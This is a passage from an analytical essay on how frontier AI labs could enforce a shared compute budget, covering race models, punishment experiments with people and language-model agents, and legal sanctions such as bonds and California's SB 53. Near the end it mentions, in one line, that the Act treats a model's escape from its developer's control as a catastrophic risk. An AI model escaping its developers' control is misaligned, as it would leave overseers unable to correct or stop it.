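| 0% | 0.90 | 6 periods |
| 5% | 0.855 | 4 periods |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3 periods |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2 periods |
| 30% | 0.63 | 1 period |

At 50%, even discovery after one period comes too late.

The table still overstates how long the delay can be before deterrence fails, because it leaves out any prize for finishing first. Suppose there are two labs and a prize worth 40. If the race ends while both are complying, each has an even chance of winning. If it ends while one is secretly cheating, the cheater wins for certain. After the agreement breaks down, both race at full speed and the chances are even again. If the race has a 5% chance of ending in each period, the prize adds 1 per period to c and d but 2 to t. The payoffs become 7 for cheating, 4 for cooperation and 2 after breakdown, and the longest delay that still deters cheating falls from four periods to three.

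With a prize of 400, no delay is short enough to deter cheating. Breakdown of the agreement hardly matters to a lab that cares mostly about the prize, because its chance of winning is the same afterward as it was under the agreement. Cheating doubles that chance for as long as it lasts. To deter such a lab, the others would need a penalty that lowers its chance of winning.

### Slowing the offender down

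The computer scientist The Anh Han and collaborators have studied such penalties in a series of models. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic one. Developers race in pairs over W steps, and each acts either safely or unsafely in each round. Acting safely costs 1 per round and gives a speed of 1. Acting unsafely costs nothing and gives a speed of s, which is 1.5 in most examples. The two developers share a market payment of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that always acts unsafely loses everything with probability r, the risk of a disaster.

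The model uses evolutionary game theory. Its 100 simulated developers tend to copy whoever earns more per round rather than calculate the best strategy, and Han and colleagues work out which strategies are common in the long run.

If the race has 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step and dwarfs the market income. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe ones also get half each, but they finish 1.5 times as fast, so their earnings per round are 1.5 times as high if no disaster strikes. Safety is better for the pair when 1 > s(1 − r), that is, when

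r > 1 − 1/s,

or 0.33 for s = 1.5. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against one safe and one unsafe rival, it collects three half-prizes where a safe developer collects one. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only when

r > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 0.78. Between these two values lies what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where developers would all earn more by being safe and nevertheless end up unsafe.

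Reciprocity doesn't help in this short race. When Han and colleagues added a strategy that starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move, the results didn't change. They also gave unsafe developers a chance of being found out and losing that round's income, but this makes little difference to a developer that goes on to win 10,000. In a race of a million steps, where the prize comes to only 0.01 per step, the risk of detection does matter, and both reciprocators and unconditionally safe developers do well. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the threat of ending cooperation deters labs that care mainly about their current income but not those that care mainly about the prize.

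In the model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), developers can reduce one another's speed. A punisher always acts safely. After a rival's unsafe round, it reduces the rival's speed by a fixed amount and its own by an amount that may differ. Han and colleagues suggest that, in practice, a punisher might report misconduct to the authorities and the media, or refuse to share knowledge and collaborate.

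Suppose first that both lose the same amount of speed, k. If k is smaller than s, a race between a punisher and an unsafe developer lasts n = (W − k)/(s − k) rounds. For a large prize, punishers gain ground against unsafe developers when

r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/n).

With k = 0, the threshold is 0.78, as before. With k = 1, the punisher stops and the offender's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The offender still wins, but it takes 198 rounds instead of about 67, so it earns much less per round and the threshold drops to about 0.60. If k is 1.5 or more, neither finishes, and punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

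Punishment can reduce unsafe behaviour even when it hurts the punisher as much as the offender, whereas in ordinary cooperation games, according to Han and colleagues, it has to hurt the punisher much less than the offender. That is encouraging for deterrence in a race, but it seems very unlikely that a real lab's board would agree to stop the lab's own research to slow a rival by two thirds. The model avoids this difficulty because its developers follow fixed strategies and never reconsider whether to punish.

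A punishment that harms the offender a lot and the punisher only a little has the opposite problem. The punisher can end up faster than the offender and win the prize, so punishers come to dominate even where the risk of disaster is so low that developers would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They also mention that a developer might slow a competitor simply to get ahead, for example with a cyberattack, but they model only punishment of unsafe behaviour.

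The punishers are vulnerable to second-order free riding, in which other developers follow the rule but leave the burden of punishing offenders to them. Once the unsafe developers have disappeared, safe developers that never punish earn the same as those that would. The number of non-punishers can then drift upwards until too few punishers remain and unsafe developers return. In the dilemma zone, the population goes through this cycle repeatedly.

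Han and colleagues also modelled rewards, in which safe developers give up some of their own speed to help other safe developers go faster. Rewards never cause over-regulation, but they work against unsafe developers only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. In the dilemma zone, punishment does at least as well as rewards, except where a reward slows the giver a lot and has a very large effect on the recipient. In the model, punishment is the better choice when the risk is known to be high, while rewards are safer when the risk is unknown.

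### Punishing only those who promised

A compute budget differs from these races in that the offender has signed something. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added that step. Before each race, both developers may commit to acting safely, and the commitment takes effect only if both accept it. Only a developer that commits and then acts unsafely can be punished. There are five strategies:

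| Strategy | Commits? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the rival also commits, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| PS | Yes | The same as AS-in, but punishes a rival that breaks its commitment |
| AU-in | Yes | Commits and then acts unsafely |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafe |

The race again has 100 steps and the same prize, market and speeds. Under peer punishment, the offender loses 1.0 of its speed and the punisher loses 0.3 or 1.0 of its own. Under institutional punishment, an outside body, such as the European Union or the United Nations, takes 1.0 or 0.5 off the offender's speed. There is no PS strategy in this case because developers no longer punish one another.

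With peer punishment, openly unsafe developers (AU-out) dominate when the risk of disaster is low. Punishers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers that are safe without a commitment dominate at higher risks. Some cheats survive when punishing reduces the punisher's payoff as much as the offender's, but unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone is still less common than under the same punishment without commitments. Over-regulation disappears, because a developer that wants to take risks can decline to commit.

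Institutional punishment gives similar results, although the smaller speed loss is less effective in the dilemma zone. A peer loses some of its own speed each time it punishes, while AS-in developers benefit without losing any. The institutional version includes no cost of punishing, which Han and colleagues leave for future work. Their results therefore can't show whether labs would do better to fund a regulator or to punish one another.

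The models also assume that everyone sees without error what a rival did in the previous round (p = 1 and q = 0 in the notation used earlier). A real auditor who has to decide whether a project was safety research would be far less accurate. "Beneficial" here refers to the developers' average payoff, so a finding of over-regulation means that the racing companies could have earned more. It doesn't show that the public would have been better off with less safety.

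### Labs outside the agreement

In the commitment model, a punisher that meets an openly unsafe developer also acts unsafely, so it doesn't fall behind a rival that hasn't committed. It can do this because each pair runs its own race. A real lab has one research programme, so if it limits capabilities R&D under an agreement with OpenAI, it also slows down relative to every lab that never signed. Han and colleagues expect larger races to give the same qualitative results, but they haven't modelled commitments among more than two parties.

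Outsiders make a breach more attractive in two ways. A member that exceeds its ceiling can win customers from outsiders as well as from other members. A breach also adds less harm if an outsider will build the same dangerous model a few months later. In the two-lab example, if a breach also wins business worth 2 from outsiders and the harm it adds falls from 3 to 2, G rises from 1 to 4. With p − q = 0.45, the smallest penalty that deters a breach rises from 2.2 to 8.9.

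The threat to end the agreement also gets weaker, because cooperation is worth less. Suppose outsiders take business worth 0.5 per period from labs that hold back, so that c falls from 3 to 2.5, while labs that race lose nothing to them. The longest delay at which the threat still deters racing then drops from six periods to four.

The size of these effects depends on how quickly outsiders would catch up. Most of the debate concerns Chinese labs. In a detailed analysis published in December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that these labs were six to seven months behind the US frontier and would be 13 to 14 months behind without "drafting", its term for benefiting from the leaders' work by following closely behind them. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese labs can also copy methods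 that US labs have already proven, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, or steal secrets.

The longer estimate starts from compute. According to IFP, the leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. On past trends that should give a lead of about 13 months, and IFP thinks distillation recovers about half of it. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole recovers somewhat more. Other estimates are similar. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months and quotes the researcher Saif Khan's estimate that it could almost double without distillation.

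ChinaTalk then argues that the effect of a US-only slowdown would depend on the method. Limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would erase a chunk of the US lead, though probably not all of it. If US labs instead kept developing at full speed but waited longer to release new models, the true gap would probably stay the same and might even grow, since Chinese labs would have fewer recent models to learn from. A waiting period before release should therefore raise the gain from breach less than a compute ceiling would. ChinaTalk acknowledges that it would also slow capabilities less.

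Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about compute ceilings. He puts the US compute advantage over China at 9 to 1 and that of a leading US lab over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. He thinks the lab's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which fits the square-root assumption used earlier. Larsen and Dean's imaginary lab cut capabilities R&D from 64% to 19% of its compute, or to 30% of the original amount. If the US lab did the same and the Chinese lab still spent 64%, the ratio of their research compute would fall from 3.5 to about 1.04, and they would do research at almost the same speed. The US lab would roughly keep its lead, before counting any drafting. A deeper cut, or a Chinese lab with more chips than Parrack assumes, would start to erode that lead.

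New US chip controls may give the members more time. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November restricts data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A person familiar with the Chinese lab Moonshot said that losing all overseas compute could increase the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. However, large Chinese companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and middlemen may get around the controls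 by finding computing power to lease in other countries.

Members of an agreement who lead outsiders by several months can comply for a while without being overtaken, but their lead shrinks if outsiders move faster. The gain from breaking the agreement would then rise over time, and a penalty that deterred every member in the first quarter might be too small a year later.

Each lab would also act on its own estimate of the lead. Amodei writes that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington seemed to have a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough. She argues that fear of China has more to do with perceived threats than with benchmark scores. If she is right, a lab could sincerely believe that it must exceed its ceiling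 to stay ahead, even if the measured gap were stable, and deterring that lab would take a larger penalty.

All these estimates concern outsiders that are short of chips. A leading US lab that refused to sign would not be short of chips and could start taking customers from the members at once. In the commitment model, the members would respond by racing it. Under a shared compute ceiling, they could race it only by abandoning the ceiling for everyone.

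## What do experiments show about peer punishment and central punishment?

The race models assume that some developers will punish an offender even when doing so leaves them worse off. Since the 1980s, social scientists have tested whether people do this by having small groups of volunteers play simple games for real money.

### Two games

In a public goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot then pays the same amount to everyone, whoever put it there. A player who starts with y tokens and contributes g ends the round with

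y − g + aS,

where S is the total in the pot and a is what each token in it pays to each player. Since a is less than 1, a player loses money by contributing. But with n players, a × n is more than 1, so the group as a whole gains. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four, 20 tokens each and a = 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free rider among three full contributors gets 44 and leaves them with 24 each.

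In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock instead of adding to one. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a lake that holds at most 100 units of fish. The fish left after each round's catch double in number, up to that limit, so the players can take 50 units a round indefinitely. If they take 60 a round, the stock falls to 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and they empty the lake in the third.

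A ceiling on capabilities R&D resembles the public goods game, because each lab's restraint makes everyone a little safer. Sharing an evaluator's hours is closer to the common-pool game.

### When players can punish one another

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, used a common-pool game to compare communication alone, punishment alone, and a single discussion followed by repeated opportunities to punish. In groups of eight, a player could pay a fee to fine another player two or four times that amount. With punishment alone, the groups overused the resource less, but they fined one another so often that the fees and fines cancelled the gain. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt a punishment system earned about 90% of the maximum and needed few fines. But only a few groups made that choice, and they may have been more cooperative to begin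 with.

Those players stayed together, knew one another's records and didn't know when the game would end, so punishing somebody could benefit the punisher later. Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would also punish when they had nothing to gain. Their subjects played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, each player saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's income from that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and later points cost more, so three points cost 4 tokens in total and ten cost 30.

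In one version, the computer reshuffled the participants, usually 24, into new groups of four every round, so a punisher would probably never benefit from an offender's better behaviour. Players punished anyway, and they punished more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the rest of the group's. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing in the final round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of players' tokens. When the same four people stayed together and could punish each other, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the final round.

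Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline of cooperation without punishment to people who are willing to contribute when others do, but want to contribute slightly less than the others. In a group of such people, contributions fall over time even if nobody set out to exploit the rest. Compliance with a compute budget could decline in the same way if each lab interpreted borderline cases slightly more in its own favour than it believed its rivals did.

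### Revenge and the punishment of cooperators

Fehr and Gächter's players never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't take revenge on a particular person. In 2008 the economist Nikos Nikiforakis ran a similar game, again in groups of four, but told players who had punished them and let them punish back. Players retaliated against roughly a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down.

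This matters for labs because they can't carry out most peer sanctions anonymously. A lab that stops sharing security findings with a rival can expect the rival to stop sharing its own. If the rival disputes the audit finding that led to the sanction, it may see its own retaliation as punishment for a breach.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found a different problem in experiments also published in 2008. They ran the public goods game in 16 cities, with the same group size and payoffs that Fehr and Gächter had used, and let players pay one token to take three from somebody else. In many places, players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. In the rounds with punishment, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to about 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more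 common in societies where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar offences.

One plausible reason is that low contributors guessed that high contributors had punished them. If so, the lab that pushes hardest for enforcement would be an obvious target for retaliation, whether or not it kept within its own budget.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Suppose one of Fehr and Gächter's four players contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything. The free rider has 44 tokens and would have had 32 by contributing. If the other three each spend one token to assign one punishment point, the free rider drops to 30.8 and would have done better by contributing. If one of the three saves that token by not punishing, the free rider keeps 35.2 and still comes out ahead, unless another player assigns a second point.

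Leaving punishment to others is second-order free riding, which also undermined the punishers in the race models. Under peer punishment, players are tempted to do this after each breach, when they can wait for someone else to act. Under central punishment, players pay in advance for somebody to punish on their behalf. They can still free ride by not paying, but they must decide before they know whether anyone will cheat.

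In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi showed that people will voluntarily pay for central punishment. His subjects played in groups of four and could contribute to both a shared good and a punishment fund, which paid for a fine on whoever contributed least to the shared good. Cooperation rose, and the players who trusted others least were notably willing to pay into the fund.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, offered both systems at once. Players in groups of five could contribute €0.50 to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and divided among those taking part. A player could also sit out a round for a fixed €0.40. The two kinds of punishment worked as follows:

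| | Peer punishment | Central punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **When a player decides to pay** | After seeing the contributions | Before seeing them |
| **Cost to the player** | €0.50 for each person punished | €0.50 a round, even if nobody offends |
| **Loss to each offender** | €1.00 for each punisher | €1.00 for each player who paid |

The game lasted 25 rounds. From the eleventh round, anyone who contributed to the pot but didn't pay for punishment was fined as much as someone who contributed nothing. Before that, the eight groups that had both systems made little use of either, though they used central punishment slightly more. Afterwards, most players paid for central punishment in 87.5% of the last ten rounds. Peer punishment fell almost to zero, and fewer players withheld their contributions.

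In six other groups that had only central punishment, few players paid for it until they faced a fine for not paying. An agreement among labs would therefore do well to require members to pay for the auditor and to penalize those who don't. Peer punishers could also punish players who don't punish others, but this usually costs them extra each time. A single advance payment for central punishment covers action against both those who don't contribute and those who don't pay for punishment.

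Central punishment was expensive. If all five players contribute and nobody pays for punishment, each earns €1.05 a round. If they all pay for central punishment as well, each earns €0.55. In the groups with only central punishment, average earnings fell by about a third when players began to be fined for not paying for it, and Traulsen and colleagues conclude that these groups would have earned more by switching to peer punishment. They had deliberately set a high price for the central system to find out whether people would choose stability over income.

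A real auditor might cost far less relative to the stakes. If it charged each lab $50 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in early 2026. The experiment also left out much of what goes wrong with peer punishment. Players could choose only which kinds of behaviour to punish, so they couldn't single out an individual over a grudge.

But people don't always choose the central system. In 2014 Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran published experiments in which groups voted on whether to have formal sanctions, informal sanctions or none. The groups chose informal sanctions surprisingly often, and used them successfully, especially when the formal system was expensive. Informal sanctions worked better when the group had voted for them, and so did formal sanctions that were too small to deter a selfish player.

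Theorists are less optimistic that players will set up a central system on their own. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen note in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) that central punishment rarely emerges in earlier models of very large populations, because too many players leave others to pay for it. In their model, a fund that rewards cooperators, including those who pay for punishment, can get central punishment started. The frontier labs are few enough to negotiate dues directly, so they may not need such a fund, but they could apply the idea by offering early members a rebate.

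### Ostrom's evidence from the field

Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who co-wrote the 1992 study, had spent years studying how villagers, farmers and fishers share real pastures, irrigation systems and fishing grounds. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight design principles that, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), long-lasting institutions tend to share and failed ones tend to violate.

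Two of the principles deal with enforcement. The first is that monitors are users of the resource or answer to the users. The second is that people who break the rules face graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. Either other users or officials accountable to them may impose these sanctions. Ostrom's evidence therefore suggests that the punisher should answer to the people who live under the rule, but it doesn't settle the choice between peer and central punishment.

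In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of the fines, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. The rule was also easy to check because anyone could count the cows.

Ostrom thought that small first penalties worked because most users comply as long as they believe that others do too. A modest fine shows users that the monitor is paying attention, and it lets someone who broke the rule by mistake or in a bad year return to good standing. Small first penalties would be useful for a compute budget, because audits sometimes produce false positives and labs can dispute what counts as "safety research". A lab that goes one point over its ceiling might have to stay one point under it in the next period, and face a heavier penalty only if it went over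 again.

But the problem from the race models applies to small penalties. A small fine can outweigh the little a villager gains by grazing one extra cow, whereas a lab that secretly trains its next flagship model could gain billions and might not need to cheat again. So the penalty should start low for small breaches but be heavy for a large one, even on a first offence.

Ostrom's other principles describe the conditions under which monitoring and sanctions worked. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users could help change them. Users also had a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government at least accepted their right to organise. Larger systems had several layers of organisation, with small local groups at the bottom.

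Frontier labs could meet some of these conditions fairly easily, because there are few labs and they could write their own rules and appoint an arbiter. The hardest condition to meet is probably the clear boundary, since any company with enough chips can join the race without joining the agreement. The beaver trade around James Bay in Quebec shows what can happen when outsiders aren't bound by the rules. Indigenous communities there had long regulated hunting by customary law, but railways brought in many outside trappers in the 1920s, when fur prices were high. Hunters from both groups depleted the beavers. The beaver population recovered after the authorities banned the outsiders and gave the customary rules legal force.

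Ostrom's principles fit evaluator hours better than a ceiling on capabilities R&D, because she studied resources that people use up, such as grass, water and fish. Her evidence for them also comes from comparing institutions rather than from an experiment, so trust within a community could explain both its leniency with first offenders and its success at preserving a pasture.

### Experiments with language models

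Researchers have recently repeated some of these games with AI agents as players. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents each chose a group with or without sanctions, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to its pot. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

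| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The agents based on Llama, a Meta model, cooperated about as well as people did but rarely punished. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally contributed less. Agents based on o1-mini often explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025 on models that have long since been surpassed, and they warn against reading intentions into the agents' behaviour.

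AI agents also seem unlikely to write peer punishment into their own rules. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six agents proposed rules and voted on them in three games. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. In the public goods game, agents instead suggested measures such as a minimum contribution of 7 tokens or a 5% penalty for contributing less. These look more like formal sanctions, but they relied on voluntary compliance.

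An automated search for good rules produced a set that required every player to contribute everything and to punish anyone who didn't. On an index of output, survival and harm with a maximum of about 0.6, groups under these rules scored 0.47, against 0.38 for groups that wrote their own. But when Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, groups under the imposed rules still had to contribute and did worse than groups with no rules, while self-governing groups adjusted. A compute agreement could have the same problem if it kept enforcing a ceiling after better algorithms had made the ceiling pointless.

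Rehm gave agents much more power. Five of them shared the fishery described above, wrote laws as short computer programs, and voted on each one. Enacted laws took effect automatically and could fine or expel members. When fish were plentiful, the community lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 75% of runs with self-government and 52.5% without it, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, self-government made almost no difference.

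The agents often drafted laws that expelled a member but almost never passed them. Before each vote, the agents saw a preview of the law's effects. Laws whose preview named the member to be expelled passed only 1.6% of the time, while limits on catches passed 35% of the time. Rehm then reran the vote on different versions of one expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen in the future.

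This suggests that penalties should be fixed before anyone knows who will face them, as with the conversion rates for chips. The experiment isn't a clean test of punishment, because expelling a member also left more fish for the rest. The agents were also easy to sway. In votes on an agent's own removal, changing one sentence of the prompt could raise approval from 2.5% to 91%.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026, working draft) tested the Qwen 2.5 models in the game that Herrmann and colleagues had used. The option to punish didn't raise contributions, and some models punished high contributors, although this result was unstable. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds, whereas people's typically decline. The models also didn't cheat when they knew they were in the last round.

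In these experiments, an agent's willingness to sanction depends heavily on the model and the prompt. The results would be useful to anyone planning to let AI agents negotiate or enforce rules, but they aren't evidence of how the companies that build the models would behave. An agent in a game has no shareholders, customers or legal department, and it loses nothing of value when it runs out of tokens. Seven copies of one model are also much more alike than seven companies.

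### Why labs may behave differently

In the experiments with people, the subjects are usually anonymous, which limits how well the results apply to labs. Fehr and Gächter scrambled the order of players on the screen so that nobody could build a reputation. Labs know whom they are dealing with. This helps enforcement, because a lab can build a reputation for enforcing the rule consistently, but it also makes revenge easier.

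Subjects also punish because they are angry. Fehr and Gächter found that free riding provokes strong negative emotions, and they argue that these emotions make the threat of punishment credible. A chief executive may be as angry as a student in a laboratory, but a board is likely to ask what the company gains by punishing. When punishment brings no later benefit, labs might therefore punish less than the subjects did. But they would have better reasons to punish than Fehr and Gächter's strangers had, because they expect to deal with the same few rivals for years.

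In most of these games, players have equal endowments and equal power to punish. But a large lab could hurt a small one far more than the small one could hurt it, so peer sanctions might constrain only the weaker labs. Players also see exactly what everyone contributed, whereas labs would have to rely on audits with a margin of error.

In these games, a punisher never receives what the offender loses, which may be the most important difference from competition among AI labs. A lab might win customers from a rival it punished, which would give it a reason to punish even a rival that had kept the agreement.

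## Which formal sanctions could be used against a lab?

Labs can keep rivals' commercial interests out of the decision by fixing the penalty in advance and having a third party impose it. They could write such a penalty into a contract or try to bring their budget under a law that already carries fines.

### Suing over a broken budget

If the budget is a binding contract, any member can sue a lab that exceeds its ceiling. The member would have to prove the breach, the size of its own loss, and the causal link between them. The last two would be very hard to prove. In the two-lab example, the rival lost business worth 4 to the offender and another 3 from the added risk. A court might award some of the 4 if the rival could show which customers left and why. It would probably award nothing for the risk, because the loss from a disaster that hasn't happened is too speculative.

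Even if a court measured the victim's loss perfectly, damages would usually be the wrong size to deter a breach. They compensate the victim, but the penalty needed for deterrence depends on what the offender gained and how often audits expose a breach. In the earlier calculation, deterring a breach worth $2 billion to the offender required a $4.4 billion penalty, and no rival could show a loss that large from a few points of extra research.

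Courts occasionally award more than the victim's loss. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had used about 17% more than its agreed share of a river. The US Supreme Court awarded Kansas $3.7 million for its losses and another $1.8 million out of Nebraska's gains, because Nebraska had knowingly risked a breach. But the Court has special authority over disputes between states, so labs couldn't count on a similar award.

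Labs could instead agree in advance to pay a fixed sum for, say, every thousand chip-hours over the ceiling. US courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to prove, and strike it down if it is a penalty. English courts have been more permissive since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court held in *Cavendish v Makdessi* that a clause stands unless it is out of all proportion to a party's legitimate interest in the other side's performance. Avoiding a dangerous race seems like a legitimate interest, so labs that want a large agreed sum might do better under English law.

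Labs would probably prefer arbitration to a public trial because they could appoint someone who understands training runs and keep their logs confidential. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. Ordinary commercial arbitration often takes more than a year, which is far too slow for a budget with two-week periods, so the contract would need a fast procedure. Courts can also refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with public policy, so all these contractual remedies depend on whether competition law allows the agreement.

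### Bonds, deductions and expulsion

A bond removes the problem of collecting from an unwilling offender. Each lab deposits money with a bank, which pays out part or all of it if the arbiter certifies a breach. A $4.4 billion bond would equal about a quarter of Anthropic's yearly spending on compute and infrastructure, at its early 2026 rate. If the lab could earn six percentage points more on the money elsewhere, the deposit would cost it $264 million a year. A bank guarantee would tie up less cash.

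US courts also apply their rule against penalties to bonds, so an offender could sue to recover any amount above the loss it caused. But the bank would already have paid out, so the offender would have to bring the case and prove it.

A deduction penalizes a lab in compute instead of money, so nobody has to put a dollar value on the breach. Suppose a lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents uses 23% of its compute for capabilities R&D in a two-week period when its ceiling is 20%. It has exceeded the ceiling by three percentage points, or about 1 million chip-hours, so the auditor lowers its ceiling for the next period to 17%.

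If the lab gives up only one hour of later compute for each hour of overuse, however, it has merely borrowed the compute, and it gains whenever an audit misses a breach. If a breach raises the chance of a penalty by 45 percentage points, as assumed earlier, the penalty must be at least 1/0.45, or about 2.2, hours for each hour of overuse. The ratio should be higher still if research done sooner is worth more, and a lab that wins the race before the next period never gives up any hours. Since the lab carries out this penalty itself, the auditor must also check that it obeys the lower ceiling.

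Expulsion by itself may reward the offender. In the example with payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for cooperation and 1 after a breakdown, an expelled lab can openly go on earning 5 while the others keep their ceilings. Expulsion hurts the lab only if the others drop their ceilings too, or if membership brings benefits worth more than 2 per period, such as hours with a shared evaluator. The arbiter would do better to suspend those benefits and leave the offender's obligations in force.

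### Cutting off chips or cloud services

A supplier could agree to suspend a lab's service when an arbiter certifies a breach, but its contract with the lab would have to permit the suspension.

A cloud company could impose a very large penalty by taking away a lab's chips, but it can't decide which work stops. If a lab that already ignores its ceiling lost 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, it could protect its research and turn away customers instead. Chip makers have less power than cloud companies, because they can refuse new orders but can't switch off chips they have already sold. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so a cloud company could do little to it.

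SB 1047, a bill the California Legislature passed in 2024, would have required cloud companies and other operators of large computing clusters to have written procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The big suppliers haven't volunteered much either. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Nvidia's chief executive signed the White House Accord, while Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Some suppliers also own stakes in labs or compete with them, so they have their own interests in any suspension.

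### Fines under existing law

Public authorities can already penalise labs under several laws, none of them written with a shared compute budget in mind.

| Law | Who acts | What the authority must prove | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State Attorney General, through the courts | For example, that a lab broke its own published safety framework or misled the public about it | $1 million per violation |
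| New York's RAISE Act | State Attorney General | A breach of duties similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the duties on general-purpose models, or failure to take a measure that the Commission requested | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A statement likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them | Usually no fine at first; over $50,000 for each violation of a later order |

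California law offers the most direct way to sanction a lab for exceeding its budget. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so a lab could include a ceiling on compute for capabilities R&D in its framework as a protection against that risk. The Act doesn't require such a ceiling, but a lab that adopted one and then exceeded it would arguably breach state law.

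The Act would also help with detection, because it forbids a lab to retaliate against covered employees who report violations to the Attorney General. A materially false statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless the lab made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A lab that reported 19% when its managers knew the figure was 22% would have little defence.

But the lab can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could apparently abandon the ceiling and tell its rivals four weeks later. A private contract could prevent this by requiring six months' notice of any change.

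SB 53's fines are tiny compared with the gains at stake. Section 22757.15 of the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) caps them at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. If every two-week breach counted as one violation and every false report as another, a lab that cheated all year would owe at most $52 million. SB 53 would be more useful for its legal duty and its witness protections than for its fines.

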